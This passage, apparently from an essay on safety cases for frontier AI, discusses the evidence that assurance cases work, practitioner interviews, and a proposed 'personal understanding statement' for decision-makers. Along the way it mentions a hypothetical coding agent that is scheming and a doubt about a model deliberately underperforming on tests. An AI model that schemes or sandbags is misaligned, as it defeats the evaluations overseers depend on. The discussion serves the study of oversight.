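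Much of this matches Leveson's remedy, which is to try to show that the system is unsafe. Engineers do this when they write defeaters, as did the outside reviewers who built counter-cases against Google DeepMind's argument. The main remaining dispute is whether the same document can also be used to argue that the system is safe. John McDermid and Tim Kelly of York suggested arguing that "the risks are controlled" instead of that "the system is safe", and pointing out where more work is needed. Haddon-Cave endorsed this compromise.

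Reversing the task also has a weakness. If M's developer reports that it tried to show M was dangerous and failed, the value of that result depends on how hard it tried, because a half-hearted search can find nothing even when a system is dangerous. The developer would still need a warrant for the step from "we found no way for M to help a beginner" to "there is none", and a reviewer would still have to judge that warrant.

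The Nimrod case also shows the limits of the defenders' position. A structured argument can expose a weakness only to people who look. Three organisations had the chance to notice that H73 was open, and an independent adviser was supposed to challenge the case. Wilkinson can answer that an adviser lacks a regulator's power to refuse. This is a good point in favour of strong regulators, but it has little bearing on whether the format of the argument matters.

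### How little evidence there is

Both sides argue mostly from examples. Habli and colleagues looked for serious research on whether safety cases improve safety more than other uses of the same money and effort. They found very little and called the evidence base poor. All three work at York, where GSN was developed, which makes their admission somewhat more credible.

The main study Habli and colleagues found was a 2017 investigation by Rinehart and colleagues, who identified seven claims about assurance cases, including that they are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone and that they organise information better. Rinehart and colleagues relied on interviews and published papers, few of which were systematic empirical work. Habli and colleagues considered reports of successful large projects "little more than detailed anecdotes", and hard to compare because the systems differed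 so much. In a paper on safety cases in healthcare, Sujan et al. (2016) had noted the same shortage of evidence.

The gap has practical causes. Few safety cases are public, companies can't easily share data, and no manager will pay to assure the same system twice so that researchers can compare the results. Major accidents are also rare, and Wilkinson concedes that it is hard to credit a safety case with preventing an accident that did not happen.

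Habli and colleagues do not treat the lack of evidence as evidence of failure. They reject some objections for resting on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write safety cases only at the end of a project, but they regard confirmation bias as a credible worry.

Their main proposal is that researchers study how safety cases produce their effects. Most claims about safety cases are what they call *variance theories*, in which one thing changes with another, for example that teams with safety cases are more aware of risk. They want *process theories*, which explain how the effect comes about. For M, a process theory might be that having to write a warrant makes an engineer notice that the puzzles differ from real attacks, so she tells her manager and the company pays for a better test. A rival theory might be that she copies last year's warrant and nobody reads it. Researchers could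 watch a project to see which happened, without waiting for an attack.

Some of the benefit of a safety case may come from the manual work of preparing it, which may be what makes engineers understand their system. Researchers tend to treat this work as a weakness to automate away.

### What practitioners rely on

Habli and colleagues also asked for research on what people actually do. For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people who had written, reviewed or otherwise contributed to assurance cases for real industrial systems, and asked how they decided whether to believe the claims.

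The most common answers were review by colleagues or others, defeaters, and comparison with checklists. Participants preferred qualitative methods and had concerns about calculating confidence. The obstacles they mentioned were extra work, poor guidance, subjective results and doubts about whether the methods could be trusted. So practitioners seem to share some of Graydon and Holloway's scepticism about calculated confidence.

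It is harder to say how much weight practitioners give to the structure of the argument. Someone who writes defeaters needs an argument to challenge and benefits from having its steps written out. A reviewer, however, may rely on the diagram or may barely look at it and rely on twenty years of experience with similar aircraft, and both are called "review". The frequent mentions of checklists are also ambiguous, because an engineer can use one as a reminder after thinking about the system or as a substitute for thinking about it.

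Diemert and colleagues recruited participants from their own professional networks, choosing people from several industries to get a range of experience. This suits a study meant to discover which methods exist, but it can't show what share of the profession uses each one. The sample could overstate the use of defeaters, for example, if the researchers know an unusually large number of people who use them.

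Interviews are also poor evidence about cause. People can accurately report that they raised a doubt and felt more confident once they had resolved it, but they are less able to say whether they would have found the fault anyway or whether the extra confidence was justified. If a member of the Nimrod team had been interviewed in 2005, he might sincerely have said that the safety case had increased his confidence in the aircraft. The same caution applies to a 2003 review by the consultancy Vectra, which Wilkinson cites in support of safety cases. It found good support for the view that the offshore rules had improved the identification and control of hazards, but it reviewed *perceived* benefits and disadvantages.

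Practitioners disagree about what a resolved defeater is worth. Some think it returns the argument to where it was before anyone raised the doubt, while others think the author deserves some credit for finding and answering it. Some in the second group report confidence as a pair of numbers, so that 18|20 means the author has resolved 18 of 20 doubts. This method is simple but easy to abuse, because M's developer could add ten doubts that it already knew how to answer, and each would count as much as the doubt about deliberate underperformance.

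### Testing whether anyone understands the case

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues approach the problem from the decision-maker's side in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026). They argue that a good safety case used to be sufficient evidence that its creators understood the system, but that this is becoming less true because companies are under pressure to decide faster and AI can now produce coherent documents that nobody understands. If Habli and colleagues are right that the benefit of a safety case lies in the work of writing it, an AI-generated one could have every section filled in and still lack most of that benefit.

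The Nimrod suggests a slightly different problem. Even when the authors understand a hazard, the people who sign may not. Barrett and colleagues address this by asking the decision-maker for a *personal understanding statement*. It is a small assurance case with the top claim "My understanding is sufficient to make decision D", and it covers four things:

- the safety argument
- the system and its surroundings
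- the decision itself
- the reasons for framing the decision that way.

The decision-maker has to show that they can explain, reason about, make predictions from, challenge and revise each of these. They also record what they do not understand and whether that matters. For M, a board member might have to answer questions that are hard to answer by reading out the diagram, such as how better tools would affect the developer's conclusion, or what result would make them withdraw the model.

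A longer document supports the statement and justifies the understanding. Writing it includes looking for simplifications in the argument and asking whether each is true enough for the decision. For example, M's case simplifies by dividing people into beginners and apprentices, but real attackers may know a lot about one part of an attack and nothing about another.

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on an invented company, RobotCorp, which makes robots that work alongside people. RobotCorp wants to use an AI coding agent to write the software for its products, and the risk is that the agent is scheming. The six authors ran the trial themselves, using what they call role-based analysis. They started from DeepMind's safety case and the external review of it that Barrett had led.

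They report that the method was "generative", meaning that working through it changed the decision, the system and the safety argument. For example, they withdrew a warrant about human oversight that they had inherited, evidently because it looked less convincing once they had to apply it to a particular factory. They also raised questions about timing, such as what to do about faulty code in robots that customers had already bought.

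This is a useful demonstration that people who know the method well can carry it out, but it can't show much more. Nobody has taken the tests written to check the decision-maker's understanding, so we don't know whether they are practical or whether they distinguish people who understand a case from people who have studied for the test. RobotCorp also wasn't a real company with a product to ship, so the people playing roles there stood to lose nothing by asking for another month, whereas BAE Systems and the ministry's team had deadlines and budgets to worry about. The method was also tried on a much more uncertain argument, from the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which tested how widely it applies but not whether it improves decisions.

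Without the tests, the personal understanding statement would be open to the same charge of paperwork as the safety case, because "My understanding is sufficient" is easy to sign.

### Telling useful prompting from box-filling

*Probative Blindness*, a set of accident case studies from the safety literature, argues that prevention depends on people recognising that a situation they believed was safe is unsafe. If so, a safety case that prompts people to think should sometimes change what they believe, and the project's records should show them acting differently as a result.

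| What to check | Sign of box-filling | Sign of useful prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Version history | The argument grew longer, but M, its tests and its limits stayed the same. | A question about the warrant led to a new test. |
| Closed doubts | Someone closed them all in the week before release. | Each has new evidence, or a named person who accepted the risk. |
| Reviewers | They can say that a backing study exists. | They can say what it tested and where it falls short. |
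| The people who run M | They have never seen the safety case. | They corrected it. |

The Nimrod safety case would have done badly on the last three rows of the table. By contrast, when METR asked Anthropic about its training, the company investigated and revised its report, and readers can trace the revision to the question in the published review. The £6 million that Wilkinson says was spent on pipework is another example, if he is right that the safety case prompted the spending.

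None of these signs is conclusive. A developer could make small changes for the sake of appearances, and a very safe system might need none. A new test also proves little about the safety case if the engineers had already planned it. A company could address this with little effort by having engineers write down what they expect to conclude before they begin each part of the argument, and later note what changed their minds. An auditor could then pick a few entries and ask the people who wrote them what happened.
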